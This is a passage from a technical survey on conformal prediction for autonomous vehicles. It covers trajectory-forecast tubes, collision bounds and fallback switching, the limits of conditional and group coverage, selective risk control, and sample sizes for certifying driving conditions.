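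Measuring the error from the closest predicted path usually works better. The score is then small if any prediction is right, and the prediction set becomes a union of narrower tubes, one around each path. The planner has to avoid every tube, even one around a path the forecaster gives a probability of only 2%, because the guarantee is that the car will be in one of the tubes, but it could be any of them.

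*Multi-Modal Conformal Prediction Regions with Simple Structures by Optimizing Convex Shape Templates* (2023) forms the union by clustering likely future positions and fitting a simple shape to each cluster. In its vehicle example, with three possible behaviours, this made the region 68.9% smaller at about 90% coverage. Computing the regions for five time steps took 28 seconds, but a planner only has to repeat the check for whether a position lies inside, which took 0.008 seconds.

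*Hybrid Probabilistic Zonotopes for Identifiable and Refinable Predictive Uncertainty* (2026) compares a single box with a union of boxes at about 90% coverage. On Argoverse 2, a public collection of recorded driving, the union's volume was smaller by a factor of more than $10^{16}$. The boxes have 24 dimensions, so this is equivalent to making each side about a fifth as long, which is still a large gain for a planner.

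### From tubes to a collision bound

Lindemann and colleagues use the tubes in model predictive control (MPC). An MPC planner computes the best steering and acceleration for the next few seconds, carries out the first step, then replans from new observations. Their planner must keep the vehicle at least $d + r_t$ from each predicted position, where $d$ is the safety distance and $r_t$ is the tube's radius.

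If a pedestrian is within $r_t$ of the predicted position and the vehicle is at least $d + r_t$ from that position, the vehicle is at least $d$ from the pedestrian. The vehicle can therefore come closer than $d$ only if the pedestrian leaves the tube of radius $r_t$ around the predicted path, which has a probability of at most $\delta$.

If a planner computes one plan at the start, the whole tube must contain the actual path. A planner that replans at every step carries out only the first step of each plan, so only the first circle of each new forecast must contain the actual position. Every first circle during the trip must do so, which means the allowed chance of failure is divided by the number of steps. At two steps a second, an hour-long trip has 7,200 steps, and limiting the total chance of failure to 5% would require at least 143,999 calibration paths, each an hour long. The guarantee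 therefore suits a single manoeuvre, such as crossing a junction.

A 5% error budget is loose even for one manoeuvre. Limiting violations to one in 10,000 crossings, with 30 steps each, would take at least 299,999 calibration paths if the budget is divided among the steps, or 9,999 if a single score covers the whole path.

The bound also depends on premises that the calibration data can't check:

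- The system must track the agent, because a pedestrian whom the detector misses has no tube. Yang and colleagues also leave out agents with a negligible estimated risk to save computation, so their bound covers only the agents that the planner considers.
- The calibration must be valid for the paths that the vehicle meets, which also means that other road users must not change their behaviour in response to the vehicle.
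- A plan that satisfies the constraint must exist at every step. The proof assumes this, and coverage doesn't imply it.
- The vehicle must follow its plan. *JEPA-Shield* (2026) drops this premise by putting a tube around the vehicle's own predicted motion and checking the plan against every position in it. For a vehicle with a trailer, uncertainty about orientation alone can greatly enlarge the area that the trailer may occupy.

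*Predictive Semantic Safety* adds that coverage at the chosen time steps does not imply coverage between them. At two steps a second, a car driving at 10 m/s moves 5 metres between steps, so the developer needs short steps or an extra margin.

Lindemann and colleagues tested their planner in the driving simulator CARLA, at a junction with four pedestrians, using 1,500 calibration runs and an allowed failure rate of 5%. The car violated the safety distance in one of 100 test runs. By the exact binomial bound, the true violation rate is below 4.7% with 95% confidence, just under the allowed 5%.

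However, the controller in that test departed from the theory. Each run had 60 steps, but the budget was divided by only 30 because calibration data were scarce. For each look-ahead time, the planner used the smallest radius calculated at any point in the run. It could also violate the distance constraint at a penalty, because its model of the car did not match the simulator's and strict constraints could have left it without a plan. The test suggests that the planner works well in this scene but does not test the theorem.

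### How wide the tubes are on recorded driving

Whether a feasible plan exists depends mainly on the width of the tubes. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) calibrates forecasts for 49,787 paths from the nuScenes dataset with a target of 90%. Its forecaster projects every vehicle forward at its current speed and heading, so it never predicts a turn. A radius calibrated on cars driving straight may therefore be too small for cars that turn, a case the paper tests separately.

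A learned forecaster can predict turns, but its prediction sets can still be very wide. In *Scenario-aware Uncertainty Quantification for Trajectory Prediction with Statistical Guarantees*, Shu, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested the GameFormer network on eight-second forecasts using nuPlan, another public dataset. They calibrated separately for four types of scene and measured errors along the road and across it. To cover whole paths, they used one part of the calibration data to estimate the distribution of the errors and the other part to calibrate a copula, a function that describes how errors at different time steps occur together.

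They also computed a cut-off time after which a forecast is too uncertain to use. There is one cut-off along the road and one across it, and the table gives the earlier. Shu and colleagues use "roundabouts" for scenes they list as pick-up and drop-off areas.

| Scene | Coverage (90% target) | Average region (90% target) | Usable forecast (80% target) | Usable forecast (90% target) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
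| Ordinary driving | 96.9% | 96 m² | 3.9 s | 1.0 s |
| Pick-up and drop-off areas | 92.8% | 118 m² | 2.5 s | 1.5 s |
| Lane changes | 88.3% | 233 m² | 0.8 s | 0.5 s |
| Junctions | 91.6% | 691 m² | 1.1 s | 0.7 s |

Coverage was close to the target, though slightly below it for lane changes. The scoring may partly explain this shortfall. Calibration picks the closest predicted path separately for each direction, so a car can get a small score by matching one prediction along the road and another across it. The test requires a single predicted path whose region contains the car at every step, which is harder to satisfy.

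The average region at a junction is as large as a square with 26-metre sides. In one example, a car at a junction was about to turn left, but every predicted path showed a lane change to the right. A union of tubes around the predicted paths doesn't help when none of them is correct, so the margins have to be wide enough to cover the car's actual path.

The cut-offs imply rough speed limits for a car that brakes at 5 m/s² and must be able to stop within the usable part of the forecast. With the 80% target, it could drive at about 70 km/h in ordinary traffic and 20 km/h at junctions. With the 90% target, these speeds fall to about 18 and 13 km/h, because the higher coverage target leaves much less of the forecast usable. Shu and colleagues chose the risk formula and limit that set the cut-off, so it has no statistical guarantee, and they did not test a planner.

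### When to switch to the fallback

The tubes can be used to decide when the vehicle should leave its region of operation. If no plan stays clear of all of them, the vehicle switches to the fallback. Only uncertainty that affects the drive can trigger this switch. A narrow tube across the car's lane may trigger it by ruling out every plan, but a wide tube behind the car has no effect.

The switch has to come early enough for the car to stop before it reaches the tube. Suppose a car drives at 10 m/s and brakes at 5 m/s², so it needs 10 metres and two seconds to stop. A pedestrian stands at the kerb 15 metres ahead. If the tube has a radius of 3 metres two seconds from now, it begins 12 metres ahead and the car can stop in front of it. If the radius is 6 metres, the tube begins 9 metres ahead and the car enters it even under full braking. The planner should therefore accept a plan only if the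 car could still stop outside the tubes after taking the plan's first step.

*Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) describes a more general monitor, which checks during a drive whether all possible continuations of the drive meet a safety requirement. The result can be inconclusive, and a cautiously designed vehicle would use the fallback in that case too.

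Neither rule helps if someone behaves in a way that the calibration data don't contain, because the tube is then in the wrong place and the planner sees no problem. Contreras, Shorinwa and Schwager (2024), in *Safe, Out-of-Distribution-Adaptive MPC with Conformalized Neural Network Ensembles*, use disagreement among forecasters to detect such cases. Their controller works as follows:

1. Ten small networks each predict a pedestrian's next position from the last 14 positions.
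2. The controller computes how much the ten predictions vary in the direction in which they differ most.
3. If this variance is at most a calibrated threshold, the planner trusts the average forecast and keeps a fixed distance from it, without a conformal tube.
4. If the variance exceeds the threshold, the planner avoids every place that the pedestrian could reach at 4.5 m/s, roughly a running pace.

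The controller repeats the check about five times a second and returns to normal driving when the networks agree again. The threshold is the 97th smallest of 100 calibration values, so the chance of a false alarm at a normal moment is 4 in 101, or about 4%.

Contreras and colleagues simulated a car meeting a pedestrian at a crossing. In ten runs, the pedestrian followed a recorded path. In ten others, which they call "insurance fraud", the pedestrian walked normally for 1.3 seconds and then ran straight at the car.

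| Controller | Car passed a normal pedestrian | Collisions with a charging pedestrian |
|---|---|---|
| Average forecast only | 70% of runs | yes |
| Conformal tubes, after Lindemann and colleagues | 60% of runs | yes |
| Forecast with switch to fallback | 60% of runs | none |
| Fallback only | consistently failed to pass | none |

The switch combined the tube planner's progress with the safety of the permanent fallback. But ten runs without a collision are weak evidence of safety, because the true collision rate could still be as high as 26%. The tube planner also had only 20 calibration paths, which is enough for a finite threshold at 5%. Dividing that 5% error budget between even two steps would require 39 paths, so the planner did not fully implement the divided-budget method. More data would hardly have helped with the charging pedestrian, because the calibration paths deliberately excluded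 that behaviour.

The detector raised a false alarm in 12 of 270 checks on normal behaviour (4.4%) and recognised the charging pedestrian in 210 of 230. All 20 misses came in the first two checks after the pedestrian began to run. Two checks take about 0.4 seconds, during which a car at 10 m/s and a pedestrian at 4.5 m/s get about 6 metres closer.

Conformal prediction guarantees only the false-alarm rate. It puts no limit on missed alarms, because the calibration set contains no abnormal behaviour, and ten networks trained on the same data can all make the same wrong forecast. The false-alarm guarantee may also fail for new pedestrians, because Contreras and colleagues took one calibration moment from each of 100 paths and trained the networks on the other moments of the same paths. The calibration cases therefore closely resembled the training data, which could make the threshold too low.

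A second test avoided this by calibrating on 100 separate nuScenes scenes, with a larger forecaster called Trajectron++. The detector flagged a path if the uncertainty exceeded the threshold at any step. It caught 211 of 230 altered paths (91.7%) but also flagged 869 of 6,230 normal ones (13.9%). The threshold allowed false alarms at only about 4% of steps, but a path has many steps, so the rate per path was higher. To limit false alarms per path, the developer could calibrate on the largest uncertainty along each path, just as a tube uses the largest error. This would raise the threshold, so the detector would miss more of the unusual paths. The car in this test followed its recorded route, so the result doesn't show how false alarms would affect a drive.

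### Wide tubes and the frozen vehicle

A vehicle that avoids every place where someone might be can end up not moving. Lindemann and colleagues (2022) call this the robot freezing problem. In CARLA, their planner found no feasible plan when it had to plan the whole trip from the first forecast.

Replanning is the simplest remedy, since the vehicle needn't act on a forecast for ten seconds ahead if it will have a better one by then. In a simulation with three pedestrians, replanning lowered the average driving cost, which rises with speed and distance travelled, from 414 to 367. A single score per path, a union of tubes and better forecasts also help without lowering the coverage target. Yang and colleagues use their most accurate forecasters for the agents with the highest collision risk and forecasters that need less computation for the rest. They note that using these lighter forecasters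 for too many agents enlarges the radii and leaves fewer feasible plans.

Other replies weaken the guarantee. A planner that is allowed to enter a tube at a penalty will keep moving, but the collision bound no longer applies when it enters one. Planners can also predict how people will respond to the vehicle, such as a pedestrian waiting if the car keeps going. This removes many threatening futures from the forecast, but a wrong guess about who will yield is dangerous. Lindemann and colleagues wrote that existing planners of this kind offered no quantifiable safety guarantee.

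Part of the tube's width is also justified. If one pedestrian in 20 at a certain kerb steps out, a tube with 99% coverage has to include the road, and the car should slow down. Progress figures don't always distinguish justified slowing from freezing. Contreras and colleagues' runs lasted about six seconds, so a car that stopped to let the pedestrian finish crossing counted as failing to pass, even though a careful driver would have stopped too.

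## Does an average guarantee hold in each driving condition and on the accepted cases?

The basic conformal guarantee is marginal, so it averages over everything the vehicle meets. Suppose a detector's enlarged boxes contain the pedestrian 95% of the time by day and 70% of the time at night, and 80% of pedestrians appear by day. Marginal coverage is then

$$0.8 \times 95\% + 0.2 \times 70\% = 90\%.$$

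The developer has met a 90% target, but a robotaxi that works only at night has three times the tolerated miss rate.

Split conformal prediction can produce this result because it applies one threshold everywhere. If the errors are normally distributed and the common margin is 20 pixels, the two coverage rates imply that the typical error is nearly twice as large at night as by day. Margins of 17 pixels by day and 32 at night would give 90% coverage in both, and the average margin would still be about 20 pixels. Scaling the margin by an uncertainty estimate helps if the estimate rises enough after dark.

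Making the sets as small as possible on average can widen the gap. *Distribution Free Prediction Bands* (Lei and Wasserman, 2012) gives an example with two independent, normally distributed quantities, $X$ and $Y$. Because knowing $X$ doesn't help predict $Y$, the sensible prediction for $Y$ is the same interval every time. But the smallest region that contains 90% of the pairs is a disc centred on the mean. When $X$ is at its mean, the disc covers $Y$ 96.8% of the time. When $X$ is more than 2.15 standard deviations from its mean, which happens 3.2% of the time, the prediction set is empty, so it never covers $Y$. A developer who tunes only for small sets may similarly lose coverage in rare conditions.

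### Why no method can cover every input

The ideal would be conditional coverage for each single input $x$:

$$P(Y \in C(X) \mid X = x) \ge 1 - \alpha,$$

where $C(X)$ is the prediction set. Ideally this would also hold without assumptions about how the data arise, as marginal coverage does for independent cases. Vovk in 2012 and Lei and Wasserman proved that no useful method can achieve this. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, restate the result: any such method returns sets of infinite expected length at almost every input, apart from inputs that have a positive probability of occurring exactly.

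The reason is that exact inputs almost never repeat. No calibration image shows precisely the street, light and pedestrian that the car now sees, so the data can't rule out that the detector behaves quite differently on this image. The argument can be sketched as follows:

1. Take a method that claims 90% conditional coverage and give it 10,000 calibration cases. Pick an input $x$ and a neighbourhood of nearly identical inputs so small that a random case falls into it with a probability of one in a billion.
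2. Imagine a second world that differs from the real one only inside this neighbourhood, where the truth is equally likely to lie anywhere in a range of length $L$.
3. The chance that any calibration case comes from the neighbourhood is at most 1 in 100,000. The method therefore almost always sees the same data in both worlds and returns the same set at $x$.
4. In the second world, this set must contain the truth 90% of the time, so its average length must be at least $0.9L$. In the real world, it must be almost as long.
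5. $L$ can be as large as one likes, so the average length can't be finite.

A position in an image has a limited range, so its set can't be infinite, but the set would have to include most of the image. *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) describes the sets such a method must produce as trivial, and lists similar impossibility results for estimating the average or median outcome at a given input.

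Barber and colleagues use one method to show how little conditional coverage can mean. It ignores the input, returning the set of all possible answers 90% of the time and the empty set otherwise. For each input, the set contains the truth with a probability of exactly 90%, so the method achieves conditional coverage.

The result depends on making no assumptions about the distribution. If the outcome's distribution changes smoothly with the input, nearby calibration cases are informative about $x$. Lei and Wasserman's method then comes arbitrarily close to conditional coverage as the data grow, and it keeps its marginal guarantee at any sample size. But smoothness is an assumption about the detector and the world, and it may be wrong at the inputs that matter, since a slight change in the angle of the sun can blind a camera.

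### Guarantees for every large group

A developer might accept a weaker guarantee that requires coverage only in groups of inputs above a certain size. This would rule out a failure across all night driving but allow failures in very small groups.

A stricter marginal target is enough to achieve this. If the sets miss 0.5% of all cases, a group that makes up 10% of cases can't have a miss rate above 5%, even if every miss falls in that group. In general, a marginal miss rate of $\alpha\delta$ guarantees a miss rate of at most $\alpha$ in every group with a share of at least $\delta$. For 90% coverage in every group that makes up at least 1% of driving, the developer would need a marginal miss rate of 0.1%. The margins would then have to be wide enough to cover 99.9% of errors across all driving, and they would be that wide even on a clear day.

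Barber and colleagues prove that a method that has to cover every group of that size can't return meaningfully shorter sets on average. Their proof replaces the real distribution with a very long list of cases drawn from it. No two inputs on the list are the same, so the inputs of the 10% of cases with the most extreme outcomes form a group. This group has no simple description, but it is large enough for the guarantee to apply, so the sets must cover its extreme outcomes 95% of the time. The method receives only a few cases from the list, which can't be distinguished from cases drawn directly from the real distribution, so its sets must be equally wide on the real distribution.

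The remedy is to name the groups in advance and keep them simple. Barber and colleagues measure the complexity of a collection of groups by its VC dimension, the largest number of points that the groups can divide in every possible way. If each group is a ball (all inputs within some distance of a centre), the VC dimension is one more than the number of measurements that describe an input. With three measurements, such as rainfall, brightness and speed, it is 4, and useful prediction sets are possible with enough calibration data. A two-megapixel colour image has about six million values. If these are treated as continuous, balls can divide the images in so many ways that fewer than about three million calibration images give no improvement on the stricter marginal target. This is a statistical reason to describe driving conditions by a few attributes rather than raw sensor data.

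### A separate threshold for each group

The simplest way to get a guarantee for each named group is to divide all inputs into groups that don't overlap, such as day and night, and run split conformal prediction separately in each. The usual proof applies within each group because the cases in it are exchangeable. Lei and Wasserman note that a guarantee is possible for a group but not for a single input because a group has positive probability, so the calibration set contains repeated observations from it.

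A guarantee for each group requires more calibration data, because every group needs the full minimum number of cases: 9 for a 10% miss rate, 99 for 1%, and 299 for 1% with 95% confidence. The table shows how many randomly chosen cases a developer must label, on average, to find that many in one group.

| Group's share of all cases | 10% miss rate | 1% miss rate | 1% miss rate, 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
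| 20% | 45 | 495 | 1,495 |
| 1% | 900 | 9,900 | 29,900 |
| 0.1% | 9,000 | 99,000 | 299,000 |

These are minimums, and coverage also varies more between calibration sets when a group is small. For a 90% target and a night group with 200 cases, the middle 90% of calibration sets give coverage of about 86% to 93%. With 1,000 cases, the range is 88.4% to 91.5%.

The number of groups grows quickly as the developer adds attributes. Five kinds of weather, three levels of light, four types of road and three speed bands give 180 combinations, many of them rare. The developer can collect more cases of a rare combination deliberately, for example by sending cars out on rainy nights. Each group's threshold depends only on that group's cases, so the extra data do not affect the other thresholds.

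The car must also identify which group it is in. If software uses the camera image to detect rain, the guarantee applies to the images the software labels as rain, which may not be the same as the images taken in rain.

### Groups that overlap

Night and rain overlap, so separate thresholds would give a rainy night two different margins. Barber and colleagues propose computing a threshold for every group and using the largest one that applies. If the margin is 32 pixels at night and 24 in rain, a pedestrian on a rainy night gets 32. In *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees*, Gibbs, Cherian and Candès (2023) object that this can be very conservative and may take too long to compute when there are many groups.

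Their own method starts from another way to write conditional coverage. Let $M$ be 1 if the prediction set contains the truth and 0 otherwise. Coverage is $1-\alpha$ at every input exactly when

$$E[f(X)\,(M - (1-\alpha))] = 0$$

for every function $f$. The function acts as a weight on the inputs. If $f$ is 1 everywhere, the equation states marginal coverage. If $f$ is 1 at night and 0 by day, it states coverage at night. Requiring the equation for all functions is impossible, so the developer chooses a limited class of them.

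The method replaces the single threshold with a sum, such as a base value plus an addition for night and another for rain. It finds these values by quantile regression, which minimises a lopsided penalty. For a calibration score $s$ and a threshold $\theta$, the penalty is

$$(1-\alpha)(s - \theta) \ \text{ if } s \ge \theta, \qquad \alpha(\theta - s) \ \text{ if } s < \theta.$$

At a miss rate of 10%, the penalty per pixel is nine times as large for a score above the threshold as for one below it. The total penalty is therefore smallest when about one score in ten lies above the threshold. The amount added to the threshold for night affects all night cases and no others, so when the total penalty is smallest, about one night score in ten lies above its threshold. The same holds for rain, although some cases involve both night and rain.

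To get a guarantee, the method includes the new case in the regression. For each possible position of the pedestrian, it computes the score, fits the thresholds to all $n+1$ scores, and keeps the position if its score is at most the fitted threshold. The regression treats the new case like the others, so by exchangeability the balance also holds for the new case. Gibbs and colleagues also provide an algorithm that avoids repeating the regression for every position.

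For independent cases and continuous scores, coverage in each group $G$ then satisfies

$$1-\alpha \;\le\; P(\text{covered} \mid G) \;\le\; 1-\alpha + \frac{\text{number of groups}}{(n+1)\,P(G)}.$$

With 10,000 calibration cases, 20 groups and a 90% target, coverage is between 90% and 92% for a group containing 10% of all cases. For a group containing 1%, the upper limit exceeds 100%, so it does not prevent the prediction sets from being far too wide. A randomised version achieves exactly 90% coverage in every group. Both results are averages over calibration sets, not two-level guarantees.

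Jung and colleagues earlier used ordinary quantile regression, which leaves out the new case. Their guarantee applies to the particular calibration set, but it tightens slowly as that set grows. In simulations by Gibbs and colleagues, the earlier method fell noticeably short of its coverage target when the number of fitted parameters was 5% to 10% of the number of calibration cases, while the newer method stayed close to the target.

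*Kandinsky Conformal Prediction* (2025) allows partial group membership, so dusk could count as half day and half night. It also allows groups that depend on the true answer, such as "cyclists in rain". It extends the method of Gibbs and colleagues and derives an expected coverage error for this extension that shrinks in proportion to the number of calibration cases in the group. *Conditional Conformal Risk Adaptation* extends guarantees for overlapping groups to losses that come in degrees, such as the share of missed pixels.

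None of these guarantees covers a combination of conditions that the developer has not listed. Suppose night makes up 20% of cases, rain 10% and rainy nights 2%. If coverage is 60% on rainy nights, 93.3% on dry nights and 97.5% on rainy days, it is still 90% at night overall and 90% in rain overall. To guarantee coverage on rainy nights, the developer would have to add them as a separate group, with enough data to make the guarantee useful.

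The functions can also vary gradually instead of describing groups. For example, if a weight rises with rainfall, the guarantee holds for a mix of conditions shifted toward heavier rain in proportion to that weight. *Conformal prediction with local weights* (2023) similarly equates coverage inside a single region with coverage after a covariate shift that leaves only inputs from that region.

The impossibility result applies again if the class of functions is too rich. When the regression has at least as many fitted parameters as there are cases, including the new one, it can pass through every score, and the method returns every possible answer. Gibbs and colleagues prevent this by penalising complicated fits. Coverage then differs from the target for some weights, but the method can estimate the difference.

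### Predicting the path of a damaged vehicle

*Equalized Coverage in Motion Control Performance Prediction for Self-Adaptive Road Vehicles* (Reuter, Schubert and colleagues, 2026) tests separate thresholds on a simulated vehicle that can drive, brake and steer each of its four wheels independently. If some actuators are damaged, the vehicle may still be able to change lanes, but less precisely. A small network predicts an interval for the largest sideways deviation from the planned path, and the vehicle rejects a manoeuvre if the interval's upper limit exceeds the free space in the lane. If it rejects every manoeuvre, it stops in its lane.

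The data come from 33,300 simulated runs on 222 road segments measured along a ring road in Braunschweig, Germany. The runs cover every combination of segment, 15 manoeuvres and 10 actuator settings, one intact and nine with random damage. Reuter and colleagues held out 4,000 runs for calibration and 4,000 for testing, and trained the network on the rest.

They divided the runs into two groups by the sharpest curve on the segment, with the boundary at a radius of about 330 metres. They trained one network on both groups, which saves data, and calibrated each group separately. The table gives coverage on the test runs for a target of 90%.

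| Runs | One threshold | Separate thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| Straighter roads | 94.3% | 90.5% |
| Sharper curves | 84.8% | 90.8% |
| All runs | 90.8% | 90.6% |

With a single threshold, the overall miss rate looks acceptable, but the rate in sharper curves is 15.2% instead of 10%. Separate thresholds almost eliminate this difference without changing overall coverage.

Reuter and colleagues found no guidance in the original method on how to choose the groups, so they ranked the possible variables in several ways. Curvature came first in two rankings of how informative each variable is about the deviation. They also tested statistically whether the size of the errors varies with each variable. The highest-scoring variable in that test, at 2,685, was whether at least two actuator limits had fallen to a tenth of normal or less. Curvature scored 370. They chose curvature because it worked best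 when they trained the network, and they report coverage only for the two curvature groups. Coverage could therefore still be well below 90% for severely damaged vehicles, which most need a reliable prediction.

The test is also easier than a real deployment. Each segment appears in 150 runs, and 4,000 is not a multiple of 150, so the split was probably by run rather than by road. The test runs would then mostly use roads that also appear in the training and calibration data. Reuter and colleagues also discarded candidate networks whose coverage on the test set was more than one percentage point from the target, so the overall coverage they report was bound to be close to the target. They state that the method gives no information about conditions outside the data, and that simulation can't guarantee the predictor's validity on a real vehicle.

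### How abstaining changes coverage

The cases that a system accepts can also have lower coverage than the average. Suppose a classifier has 90% marginal coverage and the vehicle accepts its answer for 60% of inputs. Coverage might be 85% on the accepted inputs and 97.5% on the others, since

$$0.6 \times 85\% + 0.4 \times 97.5\% = 90\%.$$

Coverage can easily be lower on accepted inputs than on rejected ones when the rule accepts confident answers. The prediction set for a confident answer often contains a single class, so if that class is wrong, the set misses the true one. When the network is unsure, the set may contain five classes, one of which is usually right. Abstaining on the unsure inputs removes these large sets, which had raised the average coverage.

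The vehicle acts on the accepted inputs, so the guarantee it needs is

$$P(Y \in C(X) \mid X \text{ accepted}) \ge 1 - \alpha.$$

Coverage on the accepted cases is called selection-conditional coverage. It is easy to obtain if the developer fixes the acceptance rule before looking at the calibration set. The accepted inputs are then another group, and the developer calibrates using only the cases in the calibration set that pass the same rule. With 10,000 calibration cases and an acceptance rate of 60%, about 6,000 remain.

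The difficulty arises when the calibration data also determine the acceptance rule. The calibration cases then help set the threshold and the new input does not, so they are no longer exchangeable after selection. In an extreme case, a system accepts a new input only if its confidence in that input is higher than its confidence in every calibration case. No calibration case passes that test, so none can represent an accepted input. A milder rule, such as accepting inputs above the calibration set's 40th percentile of confidence, has the same flaw to a much smaller degree.

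### Selective Conformal Risk Control

Xu, Guo and Wei (2025), in *Selective Conformal Risk Control*, show that the accepted cases remain exchangeable with one another if the acceptance rule is symmetric, meaning that it treats the new case and the calibration cases alike. This is because reordering the cases doesn't change which ones a symmetric rule accepts. The paper proposes two methods that aim to accept at least a set share of cases and to keep the average loss on those cases within a set limit.

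The first, SCRC-T, computes the acceptance threshold from the confidence scores of the $n$ calibration cases and the new case. It then applies conformal risk control to the accepted calibration cases. For a fixed or symmetric threshold, the expected loss on an accepted input is at most the target. The calculation must be repeated for every new input, which would be a burden for a detector that processes many objects per second.

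SCRC-I computes the threshold once, from the calibration cases alone. It counts the loss of every rejected case as zero and limits the average loss over all cases, which avoids having to select cases. Dividing this average by the acceptance rate gives the average loss on the accepted cases. Since the true acceptance rate is unknown, the method uses a lower bound on it. With 10,000 cases, an observed acceptance rate of 60% and 95% confidence, the bound is 58.6%. To keep the average loss on accepted cases to at most 10%, the average over all cases must be at most 5.86%.

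The theory does not fully cover either method as used. The published algorithm tries many acceptance thresholds and uses the calibration labels to pick the one that gives the smallest prediction sets. The proof for SCRC-T requires a fixed or symmetric threshold, and a threshold picked this way is neither. The proof for SCRC-I also seems to have a gap. It includes the claim that the loss limit holds with high probability for the calibration set at hand, but conformal risk control limits only the average loss over calibration sets. Choosing the threshold on separate data would solve the first problem, and Learn then Test could provide the high-probability guarantee.

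Xu and colleagues tested both methods on the CIFAR-10 photographs and on about 35,000 retinal images that doctors had graded for disease, with 100 random repetitions each. They did not test on driving data. Both methods met their targets. The table shows the results for SCRC-I with a target acceptance rate of 70%, a loss limit of 10% and 95% confidence.

| Images | Loss on accepted images | Classes per set |
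|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 10 classes | 9.60% | 2.45 |
| Retinal images, 5 grades | 9.35% | 2.57 |

The accepted images had much smaller sets than the rejected ones, but an average of 2.45 classes is large for CIFAR-10. Geifman and El-Yaniv's network misclassified 6.79% of CIFAR-10 photographs without abstaining, so it would have met the 10% limit with a single guess per image. The experiments also omit the obvious comparison, calibrating on all images and then abstaining, so they show that the new methods stay within the limit but not how far the uncorrected approach would exceed it.

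Calibrating on accepted cases gives a guarantee that holds only on average over those cases, so accepted cases at night can still fall short of it. If the acceptance rule is fixed, accepted night cases can form a group with its own threshold. If 2,000 of 10,000 calibration cases are from the night and the system accepts 40% of those 2,000, the group's threshold is calibrated on 800 cases.

### Two thresholds, one guarantee

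*Beyond Confidence*, the camera and laser perception study that found more abstention as conditions worsened, combines conformal prediction with abstention but does not calibrate on the accepted cases. It applies two thresholds to the same score, the negative logarithm of the probability the network gives a class. The conformal threshold determines which classes enter the prediction set and comes with the usual 90% marginal guarantee. The abstention threshold determines when the system declines to answer.

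Only the conformal threshold has a guarantee. The abstention threshold maximises the difference between the share of bad cases rejected and the share of good cases rejected. That is a reasonable compromise, but it doesn't limit the error rate among accepted inputs. The rule is also incomplete because the score uses the probability of the true class during calibration. The true class is unknown when the car is driving, and the paper doesn't specify which class to use instead.

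The study was aimed at automated driving but used no road data. It tested photographs from CIFAR-100 and ImageNet and three-dimensional objects from ModelNet40, and simulated rain, fog, snow and motion blur at five levels of severity. The results vary by dataset:

- On CIFAR-100, coverage fell from 92.3% to 77.2% as motion blur increased.
- On ImageNet, coverage in fog was 90.0% in mild conditions and 91.1% in severe ones, while other disturbances reduced it gradually.
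- On ModelNet40, coverage stayed above 84.5%, which still allows it to be more than five percentage points below the target.

The paper's summary nevertheless claims coverage above 90%. The drop doesn't contradict the conformal theorem, because blurred images are not exchangeable with clear calibration images. The prediction sets grew from about 1.9 to 6.8 classes on CIFAR-100 as conditions worsened, but evidently not enough to compensate for the blur.

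The reported rise in abstention from 13.5% to 63.4% also mixes datasets, since the lower figure is for ModelNet40 in mild conditions and the higher one is for ImageNet in rain. ImageNet's abstention rate was already around 50% in mild conditions. On CIFAR-100, motion blur raised the rate from 27% to 58%.

All the coverage figures include inputs on which the system would have abstained, and the paper gives none for the accepted inputs alone. For CIFAR-100 under severe blur, the system accepts 42% of images, and the prediction sets miss the truth on 22.8% of all images. Coverage on the accepted images could therefore be anywhere from 46%, if every miss is on an accepted image, to 100%, if every miss is on a rejected one.

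## How can a region described by place, weather and light be certified?

Separate thresholds help only in groups the developer has named. To declare a region such as "these districts, dry or wet, by day or at dusk", the developer must find conditions where the model seems reliable, then prove that its failure rate there stays below a limit. The two tasks need different data, because conditions chosen for their few failures look more reliable in the data used to choose them than they are.

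### From cells to a declared region

The procedure has five steps:

1. Define a case and a failure. A case could be one encounter with a pedestrian, and a failure a gap in detection long enough to endanger that person.
2. Divide the conditions into cells that don't overlap, using attributes such as road type, weather and light.
3. Use one part of the labelled data to propose a list of cells. The developer may look at every failure, redraw the cells and retrain the model as often as necessary.
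4. Freeze the model, the cells and the list.
5. Compute an upper bound on the failure rate in each listed cell from data that nobody has used so far, and declare the cells whose bound is within the limit.

Two types of road, two kinds of weather (dry and rain) and three levels of light (day, dusk and night) give 12 cells. Suppose the failure rate must be at most 1% in each cell, and the developer wants 95% confidence that all 12 claims are true together. By the binomial bound, a single cell tested alone at 95% confidence needs 299 failure-free cases.

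Testing 12 cells that way could produce at least one false claim with a probability of 46%. The developer therefore allows each cell a twelfth of the 5%:

$$n \ge \frac{\ln(0.05/12)}{\ln 0.99} = 545.3,$$

which means 546 failure-free cases per cell. The requirement per cell grows only with the logarithm of the number of cells, but the total grows much faster.

| Cells tested | Failure-free cases per cell | Total |
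|---|---|---|
| 1 | 299 | 299 |
| 12 | 546 | 6,552 |
| 180 | 815 | 146,700 |

The search justifies the data it uses because it spares the developer from testing cells that are unlikely to pass. The 12 bounds hold simultaneously, so the developer can drop any cell that fails and declare the others. The developer may not move a boundary after seeing where the failures fell, or retrain the model and test it again on the same cases. A second attempt needs new cases and its own share of the 5%, so a developer who plans for two attempts needs 615 failure-free cases per cell in each attempt.

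A test with the minimum number of cases, 546, allows no failures, so it often rejects good cells. A cell with a true failure rate of 0.1%, a tenth of the limit, would pass only 58% of the time. On average, the test would reject five of 12 such cells. With 1,500 cases per cell, the test can allow up to five failures, and all 12 cells would pass about 95% of the time.

Fixed-sequence testing, from Learn then Test, needs only 299 failure-free cases per cell if the developer uses the search data to order the cells from most to least reliable. But testing stops at the first cell that doesn't pass, so if every cell has a true failure rate of 0.1%, fewer than three of the 12 pass on average.

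For a single image, the algorithm in *Scalable Certified Segmentation via Randomized Smoothing* (2021) uses one set of random samples to guess each pixel's class and another to test the guess, because using the same samples for both would bias the test towards the guess. The test also corrects for the number of pixels tested.

The cases must also be independent, so the developer has to spread the 546 encounters over many drives. Independence is easier to achieve in simulation. For example, *CORE-RL* (2026), which certifies control policies learned by trial and error, draws a new starting state and new noise for every run.

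### One bound for the region or one for each cell

A developer could bound the failure rate of the region as a whole rather than of each cell. That takes 299 failure-free cases instead of 6,552, but the bound applies only to the average failure rate, so the rate in an individual cell can exceed it.

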